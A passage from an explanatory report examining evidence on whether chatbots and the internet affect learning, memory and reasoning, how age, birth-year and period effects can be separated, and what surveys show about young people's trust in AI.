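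McGill University's *Digital amnesia has been exaggerated* explains the idea with the example of a husband who asks his wife when a friend's birthday is instead of remembering it. The habit is older than computers. A person who writes a shopping list may forget what is on it but remember which pocket it is in.

Two later studies did not confirm the result of the colour-naming experiment. In 2018 Colin Camerer and colleagues published replications of 21 social science experiments from *Science* and *Nature*. From the paper by Sparrow and colleagues they chose the colour-naming experiment, and found no significant effect, although they tested enough people to have a good chance of finding one. The original team had not supplied its materials, and Sparrow later pointed out problems with the replication's design. Hesselmann (2020) also tried to replicate the effect, in *No conclusive evidence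 that difficult general knowledge questions cause a “Google Stroop effect”*, but his result was inconclusive.

We can't infer much from this failure about the memory experiments, which Camerer's project did not repeat. The Hechinger Report blurs the difference. It says other researchers failed to replicate the Google effect in similar memory experiments, and cites a 2018 article in which 24 researchers called the effect dubious. If this is Camerer's article, as the date and number of authors suggest, its evidence came from a colour-naming task. Schooler and Storm (2021) did repeat the experiment on saving and erasing. They found that people remembered saved information less well than erased information, but only if they had reason to believe the computer would save it reliably.

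The memory effect may well be real, but modest and dependent on circumstances. Leaving facts to a computer is also a sensible way to use a limited memory, unless the computer fails or the person needs those facts in order to think. For example, a doctor can look up a rare dosage, but she has to remember a disease to consider it as a diagnosis.

Commentators drew much larger conclusions from the effect. De Bruyckere, Kirschner and Hulshof (2016), in *Technology in Education*, cite books warning that the internet is making people stupid, and a 2015 scientific review that said digital natives "gravitate toward" shallow processing of information. They also cite the psychologist Steven Pinker's more cheerful suggestion that Google frees the brain for better things. They found no conclusive evidence for either side. Both sides treated short experiments, mostly on students, as evidence about what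 the internet had done to a whole society or generation.

### Practising with a chatbot

Chatbots are easier to study than the internet was, because researchers can still find people willing to do without them for an hour or two. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports one of the largest trials, which took place in a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023.

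Nearly a thousand students in three year groups took part. In each of four sessions, a teacher went over some mathematics, the students practised it, and then they took an exam on it without notes or AI. The researchers assigned whole classes at random to practise in one of three ways. Some classes had only their books and notes. Others also had "GPT Base", which used GPT-4 and worked like ordinary ChatGPT. The rest had "GPT Tutor", which used the same model with extra instructions. Teachers had supplied it with the solutions and common mistakes, and it was supposed to give hints without giving the answer away.

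| | Practice score | Exam score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | No significant difference |

The figures compare each group with students who had only books and notes. Both chatbots greatly improved students' practice results, but neither improved their exam results, and the plain chatbot made their exam results worse.

Bastani and colleagues think students used GPT Base as a crutch. Many just asked it for the answer, even though it got the problems wrong about half the time. Today's chatbots would make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics. That should help students who read the explanations, but it would also make copying more rewarding. The trial therefore can't show whether a newer model would do more harm or less.

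The students misjudged their own learning. Those with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less than the others, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better in the exam when they had not.

The 17 per cent lower score means that the students missed some of the benefit of a practice session, not necessarily that they lost any ability they had before. The exams came straight after the practice, so they can't show whether the students caught up later.

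### Gains, losses and no change

Other trials suggest that how people use a chatbot matters a great deal. The clearest gains come from Kestin and colleagues' *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning* (2025), a trial with 194 physics students at Harvard University. Each student learned one topic at home with an AI tutor and another in a well-taught class. They learned about twice as much with the tutor, typically in less time. The researchers had given the tutor worked solutions and told it to guide students one step at a time. This is good evidence that AI can teach, though Harvard physics students may be unusually willing to work through the steps.

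In 2026 Shen and Tamkin published *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a trial for the AI company Anthropic. They asked 52 programmers, most early in their careers, to complete tasks using a software library new to them. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant. In a quiz right afterwards, the programmers with AI averaged 50 per cent and those without it 67 per cent. The AI had not made them significantly faster at the tasks. Those who asked the assistant to explain things tended to do better in the quiz than those who had it write the code. But the programmers chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may already have been more curious or able.

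*Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) compared four kinds of chatbot. Its 85 participants, at European universities, had to understand an academic concept and solve a logic puzzle. One group used a standard chatbot. The second got hints, the third had to compare different answers or approaches, and the fourth got explanations in the voice of a "future self", a better-informed version of the student.

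People who used the standard chatbot learned the least but felt that they understood a lot. Hints led to the most learning without a matching rise in frustration. The future-self explanations took more effort, but people in that group were the most accurate about how much they understood. Each group had only about 21 people, so the ranking could change in a larger study. The experiment also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the standard chatbot was worse than a textbook.

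*Critical Thinking with Generative AI* (Zahra, He and colleagues, 2026) followed 14 American undergraduates through a term-long statistics course. The students had to think about a problem alone, discuss it with ChatGPT and then report how their thinking had changed. By the end, their scores for statistical learning and most of their ratings of their own AI skills had risen, but their scores on a standard test of critical thinking had not changed.

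The result was disappointing for a course meant to improve critical thinking, but it isn't evidence of harm. Fourteen students are too few to detect a modest change in either direction. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether ChatGPT contributed to any gain in statistical knowledge, since students would probably learn statistics from the course anyway. The course was designed to make ChatGPT a discussion partner, but students most often used it to check their answers.

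### Workers who say they think less

A survey by Lee and colleagues (2025) is often cited alongside these trials, though it is a different kind of evidence. It asked 319 people who used generative AI at work about their critical thinking. According to Zahra and colleagues' summary, people with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in themselves reported more. The workers also said they put less of their thinking into producing material and more into checking facts, fitting the AI's answers into their work and overseeing the task.

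Lee and colleagues asked workers how much effort they put into thinking, but did not test their thinking. Eleftheriou and colleagues nevertheless describe the survey as finding a link between trust in AI and the "performance" of critical checks, which suggests that someone observed the workers carrying them out. A worker who reports less effort may have stopped thinking about something important, or just about the layout of a routine email. People may also trust AI more with easy tasks, which need less thought anyway.

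The trials give another reason for caution about such reports. Turkish students who had learned less didn't notice, and people using a standard chatbot in Eleftheriou's experiment overestimated their understanding. If people can't tell how much they have learned in an hour, they may also misjudge, in either direction, how AI has affected their thinking at work.

### Is handing over reasoning different?

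The best argument that AI differs from earlier technology builds on Westerbeek's point that a search engine finds pages while a chatbot gives an answer. The chatbot can also do the reasoning that leads to the answer. If a student asks a chatbot whether her town should ban cars from its centre, she doesn't have to notice that two articles disagree, decide which is more convincing or work out whether a study of Copenhagen applies to a small, hilly town. Calculators also take over a kind of reasoning, but only for problems someone has already turned into sums.

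If the argument is right, people should reason less well about a question after using a chatbot than after using a search engine. Stadler, Bannert and Sailer tested this in *Cognitive Ease at a Cost* (2024). They randomly assigned 91 university students to use ChatGPT or Google to research whether people should worry about nanoparticles in sunscreen. The ChatGPT users found the work less demanding but gave weaker reasons for their recommendations. The MIT essay experiment also fits the argument, since only the ChatGPT users had trouble quoting their essays.

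The results for the plain chatbot in Turkey support the same conclusion. Students had the chatbot do the steps that the exam would test, and they did worse in the exam. This goes further than the Google effect, in which people forgot a fact but remembered where to find it. People usually know when they have forgotten a fact, such as the capital of Mongolia, but a student who has just read a chatbot's clear proof may wrongly believe that she could have written it herself, and may not find out until the exam.

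But a chatbot that can do students' reasoning for them doesn't have to. GPT Tutor and GPT Base used the same model, and only GPT Base lowered exam scores. The Harvard tutor left students plenty of thinking to do, and they learned more than they did in class. So the effect of AI on learning depends on whether it explains the work to students or does it for them.

None of these trials shows that handing over reasoning causes a lasting loss of the ability to reason. They mostly measured what people had learned about one subject within minutes or hours. A student who skips practice in reasoning in every subject for ten years could plausibly end up reasoning badly, but this is an extrapolation, and the history of research on multitasking is a good reason to wait for larger and longer studies before relying on it.

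### Why this is not yet a generation

Even if the harmful results are all correct, they would still be effects of using the technology, not of when someone was born. In Turkey, the students who did worse in the exam went to the same school as the comparison group and were born in the same few years, but the groups differed in what they had practised with. Shen and Tamkin found a similar loss among working programmers, all of whom had learned to read, write and reason before ChatGPT existed.

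Using AI could create a difference between generations if nearly all young people used it in the harmful way and older people did not. The surveys don't show this pattern. Teenagers vary widely in how they use chatbots, and adults under 50 use them about as much as teenagers do. The difference would also have to last, because a gap in a student's education that she could close with a few weeks of practice at twenty-five wouldn't mean she had a different kind of mind.

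Dhawan's worry about children suggests a better argument for a generational difference. Unlike adults, who can give a chatbot work they already know how to do, children may give it work they have not yet learned to do. An experienced accountant who stops doing sums by hand can probably relearn them faster than a child can learn them for the first time. The trials don't test this, because both the programmers and the schoolchildren were learning something new. A proper test would give the same chatbot to people who had already mastered a skill and to people who had not, then take it away from both groups.

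## Comparisons of age groups: separating youth, birth year and the times

The trials of learning with AI compared people of similar ages who used different tools. The claim about AI natives concerns differences between young and old people, and the evidence for it usually comes from surveying both groups at the same time. Surveying more people doesn't help separate the effects of age from those of birth year, because everyone who is young in 2026 was also born recently.

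### Why one survey is not enough

Three numbers go with every answer in a survey: the year of the survey, the person's birth year and the person's age. Give or take a birthday,

survey year = birth year + age

To isolate the effect of birth year, a researcher would have to compare people who were the same age in the same year but born in different years, and no such people exist.

Suppose each extra year of age adds *a* points to a score, each later year of birth adds *c* points, and each later calendar year adds *p* points to everyone's score. Fosse and Winship (2019), in *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data*, point out that a survey on one date measures *a* − *c*, while a study that follows the same people as they age measures *a* + *p*. By the same reasoning, comparing people of one age in different years measures *c* + *p*.

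| Design | What stays the same | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Young and old on one date | Survey year | *a* − *c* |
| The same people as they get older | Birth year | *a* + *p* |
| People of one age in different years | Age | *c* + *p* |

The three designs cannot determine the three unknowns, because subtracting the first result from the second always gives the third. Raising *a* and *c* by the same amount and lowering *p* by that amount therefore fits the data equally well. According to *Thinking Clearly About Age, Period, and Cohort Effects*, an infinite number of combinations can explain any pattern, even if researchers observe the whole population.

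### An invented survey, ten years on

Imagine that in 2026, 70 per cent of 18-year-olds and 40 per cent of 48-year-olds accept a chatbot's answer without checking it.

If the cohort explanation is right, the 18-year-olds are trusting because they were born in 2008, and they will be just as trusting at 28. If the age explanation is right, they are trusting because they are 18. They will become more careful as they get older, and the 18-year-olds of 2036 will be as trusting as they are now. A period effect can't explain the gap by itself, because it affects both groups alike, but it can explain why the figures change later. If chatbots make fewer mistakes by 2036, for example, people of every age may check them less.

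The table shows what each explanation predicts for 2036. The predictions assume straight-line trends, so a 30-point gap across 30 years means one point a year.

| Age in 2036 | Cohort effect only | Age effect only | Age effect, plus a 10-point rise for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 (born 2018) | 80% | 70% | 80% |
| 28 (born 2008) | 70% | 60% | 70% |
| 48 (born 1988) | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| 58 (born 1978) | 40% | 30% | 40% |

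A second survey could rule out an age effect acting alone. But the cohort column and the last column are identical, so no survey in 2036 could show which is right. The difference matters because, if the last column is right and chatbots stop improving in 2036, today's 18-year-olds will become more careful after all.

The first of two ways out is to look for bends and breaks in the data, which can reveal their cause. Fosse and Winship explain that the problem affects only straight-line trends. If people born after 2007 were a different kind of thinker, the figures would jump suddenly at age 18 in 2026, and the jump would have moved to age 28 by 2036. A jump that came from being young would stay at 18. The claim that a generation are "natives" implies a jump, so it is easier to test than the idea that each generation differs a little from the last. In Britain in 2007, Helsper and Eynon found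 no such jump around the birth year of 1980.

The other way is to bring in knowledge from outside the survey. Suppose the figures for 2036 match the first column, so that trust among 18-year-olds has risen by ten points in ten years. If researchers have good reason to think that changing times raised everybody's trust by between zero and five points, birth year must account for the remaining five to ten. Fosse and Winship recommend setting limits like these because readers can see the assumption and argue with it, while the assumptions in complicated statistical models are harder to see.

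### Better comparisons

ICILS tests people of the same age in different years. This rules out age as an explanation for differences between the results, but not anything else that changed between the tests.

Following young people over time shows whether they grow out of a habit, and it works better if researchers follow older people too. If today's 18-year-olds become more careful by 28 while today's 48-year-olds stay the same over that decade, the young have probably matured. If both groups become more careful, something probably happened to everyone. These conclusions are only probable, because getting older could have the same effect at 50 as at 20.

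The most convincing design compares places that got a technology at different times. For example, one region might give all its pupils a chatbot in 2027 while its neighbour waits until 2032. By 2031, reasoning scores might have fallen by three points in the first region and one point in the second. The pandemic, new phones and changes in parenting presumably affected both regions, so they could explain a one-point fall in each. The other two points in the first region would be the estimated effect of the chatbot, provided the regions would otherwise have changed in the same way.

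Even this would only show that using the chatbot has an effect. To establish a generational effect, researchers would also have to test adults who got the chatbot in 2027, show that it changed them less than it changed the children, and then test the children again at thirty.

### What happened to generations at work

Hardly any research on generations meets these standards. Researchers have spent more than twenty years looking for differences in attitudes to work between baby boomers, Generation X and millennials. In 2012 David Costanza and colleagues combined 20 studies of 19,961 people. Many of the differences they found between generations were close to zero, and they ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations for job satisfaction and from −0.22 to 0.46 for commitment to an employer.

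The largest difference, 0.62, was in whether people intended to leave their jobs. Psychologists would call that moderate, but it need not be generational. A person of 25 with no children can leave a job more easily than a person of 45 with a mortgage, whatever decade they were born in. Costanza's team concluded that meaningful generational differences probably did not exist for the attitudes they examined. Twelve years later, *Generational differences at work?* (Ravid, Costanza and Romero, 2024) observed that academics and managers still used generations to explain how employees think.

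*Are Generational Categories Meaningful Distinctions for Workforce Management?* (National Academies, 2020) is a broader review, requested by the US Army's research institute for the behavioural and social sciences. A committee of experts collected hundreds of articles for it. Most of the studies they reviewed had surveyed whoever was available, on one date. A few had used data collected over many years from people of different ages, which is the only way to begin separating the effects of age, birth year and the times. These better studies found little evidence that generations differ in what they want from work. They instead found large period effects, meaning that workers of all ages had changed together.

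In a footnote about the idea that growing up with smartphones makes a generation different, the review committee found "no evidence" that a new technology changes one cohort more than society as a whole. That finding applies directly to digital natives, but the committee was reviewing research on work, where few people had looked for changes in reasoning or memory. It is a good reason to doubt the next such claim but does not refute it.

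In May 2023, the Pew Research Center, which had done as much as anyone to popularise the terms "millennials" and "Generation Z", decided to largely stop presenting its polls by generation (Fortune, 2023). Pew complained that the field was full of material "more like clickbait or marketing mythology" than research. It would compare generations only when it had data on each of them at a similar stage of life, which usually takes decades to collect.

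This ruled out most of Pew's own archive. Its older surveys were by telephone and its newer ones are online, and on many topics people answer differently depending on the method. A millennial's answer by phone in 2003 can't be compared with a Generation Z member's answer online in 2023. Census data are more consistent, and Pew had used them to show that millennials were marrying and starting families at a very different pace from earlier generations. So some generational differences remain when the comparison is fair. Pew also suggested replacing the standard generations with narrower groups, such as people who were a certain age when the iPhone came out.

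More than 330 sociologists and demographers had supported an open letter asking Pew to drop generational labels, but Cox (2023), in *Are Generational Labels Meaningless?*, disagreed and argued that differences between generations were becoming more important. He may be right about some of them. The committee objected to the quality of the evidence, so better evidence could answer its objection.

### When birth year does matter

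People born at different times can score differently on tests of thinking. Average IQ scores rose by about three points a decade during the past century, according to two large meta-analyses cited in *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, a study of Danish men born between 1940 and 2000. This rise, known as the Flynn effect, also occurred outside rich countries. *Differences and secular trends in childhood IQ trajectories in Guatemala City* reports a gain of about 1.4 points a decade among 11-year-olds.

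Some of the best data come from Norway, where the army tested nearly all young men. In *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018), Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg analysed the scores of men born from 1962 to 1991. Scores rose up to the men born in 1975 and then fell. The same rise and fall appeared when they compared brothers. This rules out less able parents having more children as the explanation for the fall, because that would change which families the men came from without making younger brothers score differently from older ones.

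Bratsberg (2019), in *Norwegian IQ scores are falling*, adds that more men had no score towards the end of the period, and that these men tended to have low-scoring brothers. The real fall was therefore larger than the raw figures suggested, which a survey of volunteers could not have shown.

Even these data can't separate birth year from the times. The army tested everyone at about the same age, so it measured *c* + *p*. The scores of forty-year-olds may have been rising and falling too. But research on schooling gives good reason to think that at least some such differences belong to people born in particular years.

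Between 1955 and 1972, Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine. Its more than 500 municipalities made the change in different years, which let Brinch and Galloway use the two-region design on a large scale in *Schooling in adolescence raises IQ scores*. They took men born from 1950 to 1958 and compared the change in IQ scores where the reform had just arrived with the change over the same years where it had not. The timing was not random, but the researchers found no sign that it was related to anything else that would affect the scores.

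An extra year of school raised IQ at about age 19 by 3.7 points on average, according to the summary in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*. Brinch and Galloway put the whole rise across those nine birth years at a little over 1.6 points. The 3.7-point estimate assumes that the reform raised IQ only by keeping boys in school longer, but the reform also gave them a standard academic curriculum, which may explain some of the gain.

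The gains seem to last. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, combined 42 data sets covering more than 600,000 people and found that a year of education adds about one to five IQ points. In the studies of reforms like Norway's, people were about 15 on average when the law changed and about 48 when they took the test. A man who was already 30 when his town extended schooling gained nothing from the reform, while his younger neighbour kept the benefit into middle age. This is a cohort effect, a lasting difference that depends on when people were born.

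Researchers could show it because they had test scores instead of opinions, data on nearly everyone, and a cause that began at known times in known places. That cause, two extra years in a classroom, was also a large and definite change in a child's life, whereas "growing up with computers" could mean anything from programming to watching cartoons.

*Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* cautions that higher scores don't necessarily mean a generation is cleverer in daily life. But the scores do show that childhood can leave a whole generation better or worse at certain kinds of thinking, so the idea behind digital natives was not absurd. Prensky's mistake was to assume, on indirect evidence, that computers had done this.

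### Nobody over four

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so in December 2026 the oldest children who have lived with it since birth are four. Most of these children can't read yet, and researchers can't ask them to write an essay or judge a website.

Today's teenagers and their parents got access to ChatGPT at the same time. A girl who is 15 now was 11 when it came out, and her 42-year-old mother was 38. Both have had four years to get used to it, so if they use it differently, length of experience can't be the reason. The difference would have to come from the daughter having been younger when she started, or from her being 15 now.

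If the IEA keeps running ICILS every five years to test eighth-graders' computer and information literacy, the students tested in 2033 will have been about three when ChatGPT appeared. Those tested in 2038 will be the first group born after its release. It will take longer to find out whether any differences from older generations last for life.

The pandemic will complicate earlier results because school closures and ChatGPT arrived within three years of each other. Researchers were already studying the effects of the closures, for example in *Students’ intelligence test results after six and sixteen months of irregular schooling*.

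### Gerlich's survey

The study that people most readily quote on AI and young people's thinking is *AI Tools in Society* (Gerlich, 2025), which surveyed 666 people in the United Kingdom and interviewed 50 of them. It concluded that people who used AI more had weaker critical thinking, and that people aged 17 to 25 relied on it more and scored lower than older people. *AI tools may weaken critical thinking skills by encouraging cognitive offloading* (Dolan, 2025) reported this as a finding about abilities. *Cognitive Offloading*, an IEEE Computer Society article on how AI is "quietly eroding" critical thinking, also cites Gerlich's study.

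But the survey asked people to rate their own critical thinking and did not test it. Gerlich says he drew on the Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment, a test with 50 problems, but the printed questionnaire contains none of them. It has eight questions on which people rate themselves from 1 to 6, such as how often they compare sources or how confident they are that they can spot fake news. Four of the eight are about how they treat information from AI.

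The other measures are loose too. "AI tools" include virtual assistants and recommendation algorithms, so someone who lets a streaming service choose her films could count as a user. Gerlich measured cognitive offloading with questions about search engines and phones. One asks whether technology has made finding information faster, and a person could agree without offloading any thinking.

The survey is even weaker evidence about age. Its youngest group had 110 people. Gerlich does not report the average scores for each age group, so readers can't tell how large the difference was. His main regression includes education and several measures of AI use but leaves out age, so it can't show whether young people would still score lower than older people with the same education.

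Gerlich recruited participants through social media, and 48 per cent of them had doctorates, which very few people have by 25. More educated participants rated themselves higher, so the young may have rated themselves lower because they had not finished studying. In that case, the gap would close as they got older. People with doctorates may also be more inclined to say that they always check their sources, whether or not they do.

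Some of the published numbers conflict. The correlation between AI use and critical thinking is −0.49 in one table and −0.68 in the next. Gerlich (2025) issued a *Correction* in September to replace a table that had been printed twice by mistake, and stated that his conclusions were unaffected. The new table is supposed to cover a different outcome, how often people do things that need deep concentration. But its main figures for education and gender are the same as those in the critical thinking table, which is very unlikely if the outcomes differ.

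At most, Gerlich's survey shows that people who say they use AI a lot also tend to say they check information less. Using AI may have made them careless, or careless people may be more inclined to use it. Even a perfect version of the survey would have questioned everyone at one time and included no AI natives. Gerlich got ethical approval in January 2024 and submitted the paper that October, so his youngest group were between about 15 and 24 when ChatGPT came out.

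### Skills that children never learn

As Dhawan worried, children may give a chatbot work they have not yet learned to do. That could produce a generational effect even if there is nothing special about children's brains. Similarly, if a country switches to automatic cars, its younger drivers won't know how to drive a manual, while older drivers who learned in one usually still can, even after ten years with an automatic. The difference will last until the younger drivers take lessons.

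AI could do the same to planning an argument or working through a proof. The effect would depend on whether a child encountered AI before or after learning the skill, so the dividing birth year would differ from skill to skill. It would be around 2017 for reading, if children learn it at about six, and nearer 2010 for writing argued essays, if they learn that at about 13. No single range of birth years, such as 2010 to 2025, would therefore identify the people affected.

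Research on schooling partly supports this. If extra years of practice at school can still raise scores more than thirty years later, losing practice might lower them for as long. But the Norwegian boys gained from lessons at 14 to 16, well after early childhood, which suggests that people can also catch up late. The reform also kept boys in school who would otherwise have left, whereas a pupil who lets a chatbot write her history essay is still at school and may get the practice she needs in class or in an exam.

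For a whole generation to lose a skill, most children would have to skip practising it, their schools would have to let them, and they would have to keep managing without it as adults. Most children in the United States don't seem to be skipping practice yet, since nearly half of the teenagers in Pew's survey never used chatbots for schoolwork. Schools could also require pupils to do some of their work without AI. It is hardest to predict whether adults would manage without the skill. If chatbots are always available and usually right, adults may have little reason to learn what they missed, much as few people with an automatic car learn to use a clutch.

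A cohort effect could also be a gain. An AI tutor might teach algebra to children whose school has no mathematics teacher. If it taught them as much as extra schooling did in Norway, they would have an advantage over their parents for life.

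## Trust: whether young people rely on AI differently

Whether a chatbot teaches children or misleads them depends partly on how readily they believe it. Some people expect AI natives to be trusting, because AI will seem as ordinary to them as electricity. Others describe young people as unusually suspicious of it. Both groups can find surveys to support them, partly because "trust" covers several things, and a person can have one without the others.

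### Trusting a lot and trusting well

People's stated attitudes toward AI can differ from their reliance on it, meaning whether they act on what it tells them. A student can tell a pollster that she hardly ever trusts AI and paste a chatbot's answer into her essay the same evening. Neither her poll response nor her use of the chatbot shows whether her trust is calibrated, meaning that she relies on the system when it is right and not when it is wrong.

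Suppose an AI answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Two groups of people see the answers and decide which to accept.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 80 | 72 (90%) | 60 (75%) |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 20 | 17 (85%) | 6 (30%) |
| All answers accepted, out of 100 | 89 | 66 |

Group A trusts the AI more, but it accepts wrong answers almost as readily as right ones. Of the 89 answers it accepts, 81 per cent are right, barely more than the 80 per cent it would get by accepting every answer. Group B is much better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and 91 per cent of the answers it accepts are right.

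But group B also turns down 20 right answers, compared with 8 for group A. If accepting a right answer and rejecting a wrong one both count as good decisions, A makes 75 and B makes 74. Someone who accepted everything would make 80. So group B's caution is worthwhile only if believing a wrong answer does more harm than doubting a right one. With these numbers, B does better than accepting everything once it does about 1.4 times as much harm. A wrong dose of medicine does far more harm than a needless call to the pharmacist, but a film recommendation may not be worth checking.

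Polling both groups on how much they trust AI would show, at best, that group A trusts it more. To find out which group is better at telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones, researchers have to test people with answers already known to be right or wrong.

### What people tell pollsters

Recent American surveys have asked about trust in different ways. In November 2025 NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked 1,090 adults how much they trusted "the information provided by AI" (*AI Adoption Report*, 2026). Quinnipiac University polled 1,397 adults by telephone in March 2026, asking how much of the time they thought they could trust such information (*The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A few days later YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 people online how much they trusted AI to do four things, two of which are in the table.

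| Survey | Answer | Under 30 | About 30–45 | About 45–60 | Older |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NORC | Some or a lot of trust in information from AI | 55% | 42% | 55% | 50% |
| Quinnipiac University | Can trust it most or almost all of the time | 26% | 25% | 21% | 15% |
| YouGov | Trust it at least a fair amount to give accurate information | 53% | 47% | 45% | 46% |
| YouGov | Trust it at least a fair amount to make ethical decisions | 38% | 31% | 17% | 11% |

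The age bands differ slightly between surveys, and Quinnipiac's oldest group here is the baby boomers, born from 1946 to 1964.

Measured trust in AI depends more on how the question is worded than on the respondent's age. About half of adults under 30 trust AI if "some" trust is enough, but only a quarter think they can trust it most of the time. In all the surveys, the youngest adults trust AI for information at least as much as the oldest do, but the size of the gap varies. Quinnipiac found no real difference between people in their twenties and people in their thirties. NORC found much lower trust among people in their thirties, and suggests that they are wary because they have seen technology bubbles burst. The other two surveys don't show this drop, so it may be specific to NORC's sample.

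In NORC's survey, trust in AI varied more with education than with age. Among people with a bachelor's degree, 61 per cent had at least some trust in information from AI, compared with 41 per cent of people who had not gone beyond high school. The youngest and oldest adults differed by only five percentage points.

The one large gap between young and old is over ethical decisions, and it may be smaller than YouGov's survey suggests. YouGov pays the volunteers on its panel to answer, and the Pew Research Center warned in 2024 that surveys of volunteers can be especially misleading about young adults. Some people click through such surveys for the reward, and a disproportionate number of them claim to be young.

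The survey results differ more sharply on jobs. Quinnipiac and YouGov polled within a fortnight of each other but got opposite results on which generation is more pessimistic. In Quinnipiac's poll, 81 per cent of the youngest adults expected AI to reduce job opportunities, compared with 66 per cent of baby boomers. In YouGov's, 55 per cent of adults under 30 expected it to reduce the number of jobs, compared with 72 per cent of people aged 65 and over. Young people were slightly more likely to tell YouGov they were not sure, but leaving those answers out does not reverse the pattern.

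In a February poll for The Economist, YouGov (2026) asked about trust in AI generally. Younger adults were more trusting, but only a minority of every age group trusted AI at least a fair amount.

People also use generational explanations for small differences in trust. In a June survey reported by 660 AM The Answer's *Poll* (2026), most people in both the youngest and oldest groups had little trust in AI for political news, at 54 per cent of those aged 18 to 29 and 64 per cent of those over 65. The pollster, Mike Noble, said that the younger group "grew up with it", according to Power 107's *Poll*, but they were between about 14 and 26 when ChatGPT came out.

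### From friendlier than average to more hostile

Young Americans' attitudes to AI have changed quickly. If these attitudes depended on when people were born, they should change slowly, because only a few members of an age group are replaced each year. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports results from an annual survey with Bentley University. In 2023, 30 per cent of adults under 30 thought AI did more harm than good, compared with 40 per cent of all adults. By 2026, the figures were 47 per cent and 39 per cent. Young adults went from being less negative about AI than adults overall to being more negative, so a description of the AI generation's attitudes would have depended on the year of the survey.

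The share of young adults who thought AI did more harm than good rose fastest between 2025 and 2026, from 36 to 47 per cent. Each year, one of the twelve birth years in the 18-to-29 age group leaves and another enters. Even if nobody who left held this view and everybody who entered did, the share would have risen by only about 8 points (one-twelfth of the group), rather than 11. Unless sampling error explains the difference, some people must have changed their minds.

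Over the same year, the share of young adults with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30 to 20 per cent. Trusting businesses to use AI responsibly is different from trusting a chatbot's answers. A person may believe what ChatGPT tells her about photosynthesis and still expect her employer to use it to eliminate her job.

In the Gallup survey that showed weekly AI use hardly growing among 14- to 29-year-olds, the share who said AI made them excited fell from 36 to 22 per cent in a year, while the share who said it made them angry rose from 22 to 31 per cent (*The AI Paradox*, 2026). Yet 49 per cent were still curious about it. Gallup researcher Zach Hrynowski suggests that the anger may come from worse prospects for entry-level workers (Axios, *Gen Z's fading AI hype*, 2026).

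*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026), from the Pew Research Center, also describes rising concern among the young. Among all adults, the share more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 per cent in 2022 to 52 per cent in 2023, and was again 52 per cent in 2026. So attitudes shifted across the whole population around the time ChatGPT appeared, and young people's concern kept rising after the national figure levelled off.

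This looks like a period effect that has lately been stronger among the young, probably because many of them are looking for their first jobs. They may become less hostile once they find work. *Policy—not PR—will determine Gen Z's trust in AI* (Stewart and Tanner, 2026) describes the backlash as the continuation of a decade-long decline in young people's trust in technology companies. If this is right, some of the hostility has little to do with AI.

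### Booing at graduation

In the spring of 2026, students at several American universities booed graduation speakers who talked about AI. *The sound of graduating from college in the AI summer of 2026* (Hollingsworth and Gecker, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes how Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, faced repeated jeers from an audience of about 10,000 graduates at the University of Arizona. Gloria Caulfield, a property executive speaking in Florida, was booed when she called AI "the next industrial revolution", and asked the people behind her what had happened. When she said that AI had not been a factor in their lives a few years earlier, the graduates cheered.

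Their reasons had little to do with whether chatbots give accurate answers. One graduate complained that her university had discouraged students from using AI, penalised them for it and then invited a champion of AI to address them. Another had applied for about 30 jobs without success. Many of the employers had advertised for people who could "collaborate with AI", which most of her classes had banned. Michigan Public's *Advice for 2026 commencement speakers* (2026) describes a college where students had a more direct grievance, because an AI system used to read out the graduates' names missed some.

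The booing at Schmidt's speech fits the surveys, but it can't show how common an opinion is, because booing is easy to join in. Some of the noise was also about his name appearing in files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Most of the fear seems to be about the future. In a poll of 1,075 people aged 18 to 34 (Talev, 2026, *Youth poll*), 3 per cent said they had lost a job because of AI and 24 per cent knew someone who had been affected.

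The students' hostility did not stop them from relying on AI to cheat in exams, as Rogelberg (2026) points out in *College students are booing commencement speakers celebrating AI*. A student who fears that AI will take her job has all the more reason to want good marks, so using it need not be hypocritical.

Research by agencies that sell advice about young people contains similar contradictions. *Alpha Intelligence 2.0*, by the public relations firm WE Communications, calls the generation after Gen Z "unlike any previous generation". But nearly two in five of the young people the firm polled said they worried about relying on AI too much, as do many people in their parents' generation.

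### Do people who use AI more trust it more?

Frequent users report more trust in AI. In NORC's survey, 80 per cent of people who used AI every day in their personal lives had at least some trust in its information, compared with 56 per cent of occasional users and 20 per cent of people who never used it. Gallup found a similar pattern in how young people feel about AI. Of those who never used it, 59 per cent said it made them angry, compared with 18 per cent of daily users.

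NORC concludes that trust and use reinforce each other. Its survey can't show whether using AI makes people trust it, but there is direct evidence that distrust keeps people from using it. In a Pew survey reported by Search Engine Journal, 45 per cent of people who did not use chatbots said a major reason was that they doubted the chatbots' accuracy.

Comparisons over time give little support to the idea that use builds trust. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of Americans who had used AI to research something they were curious about rose from 37 per cent in April 2025 to 51 per cent in March 2026, but trust in its information hardly changed. In Gallup's survey, excitement about AI fell by 18 points over the same period among young people who used it daily. Use may have increased trust while bad news about jobs reduced it, but these figures don't show that children will come to trust AI simply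 by using it for longer.

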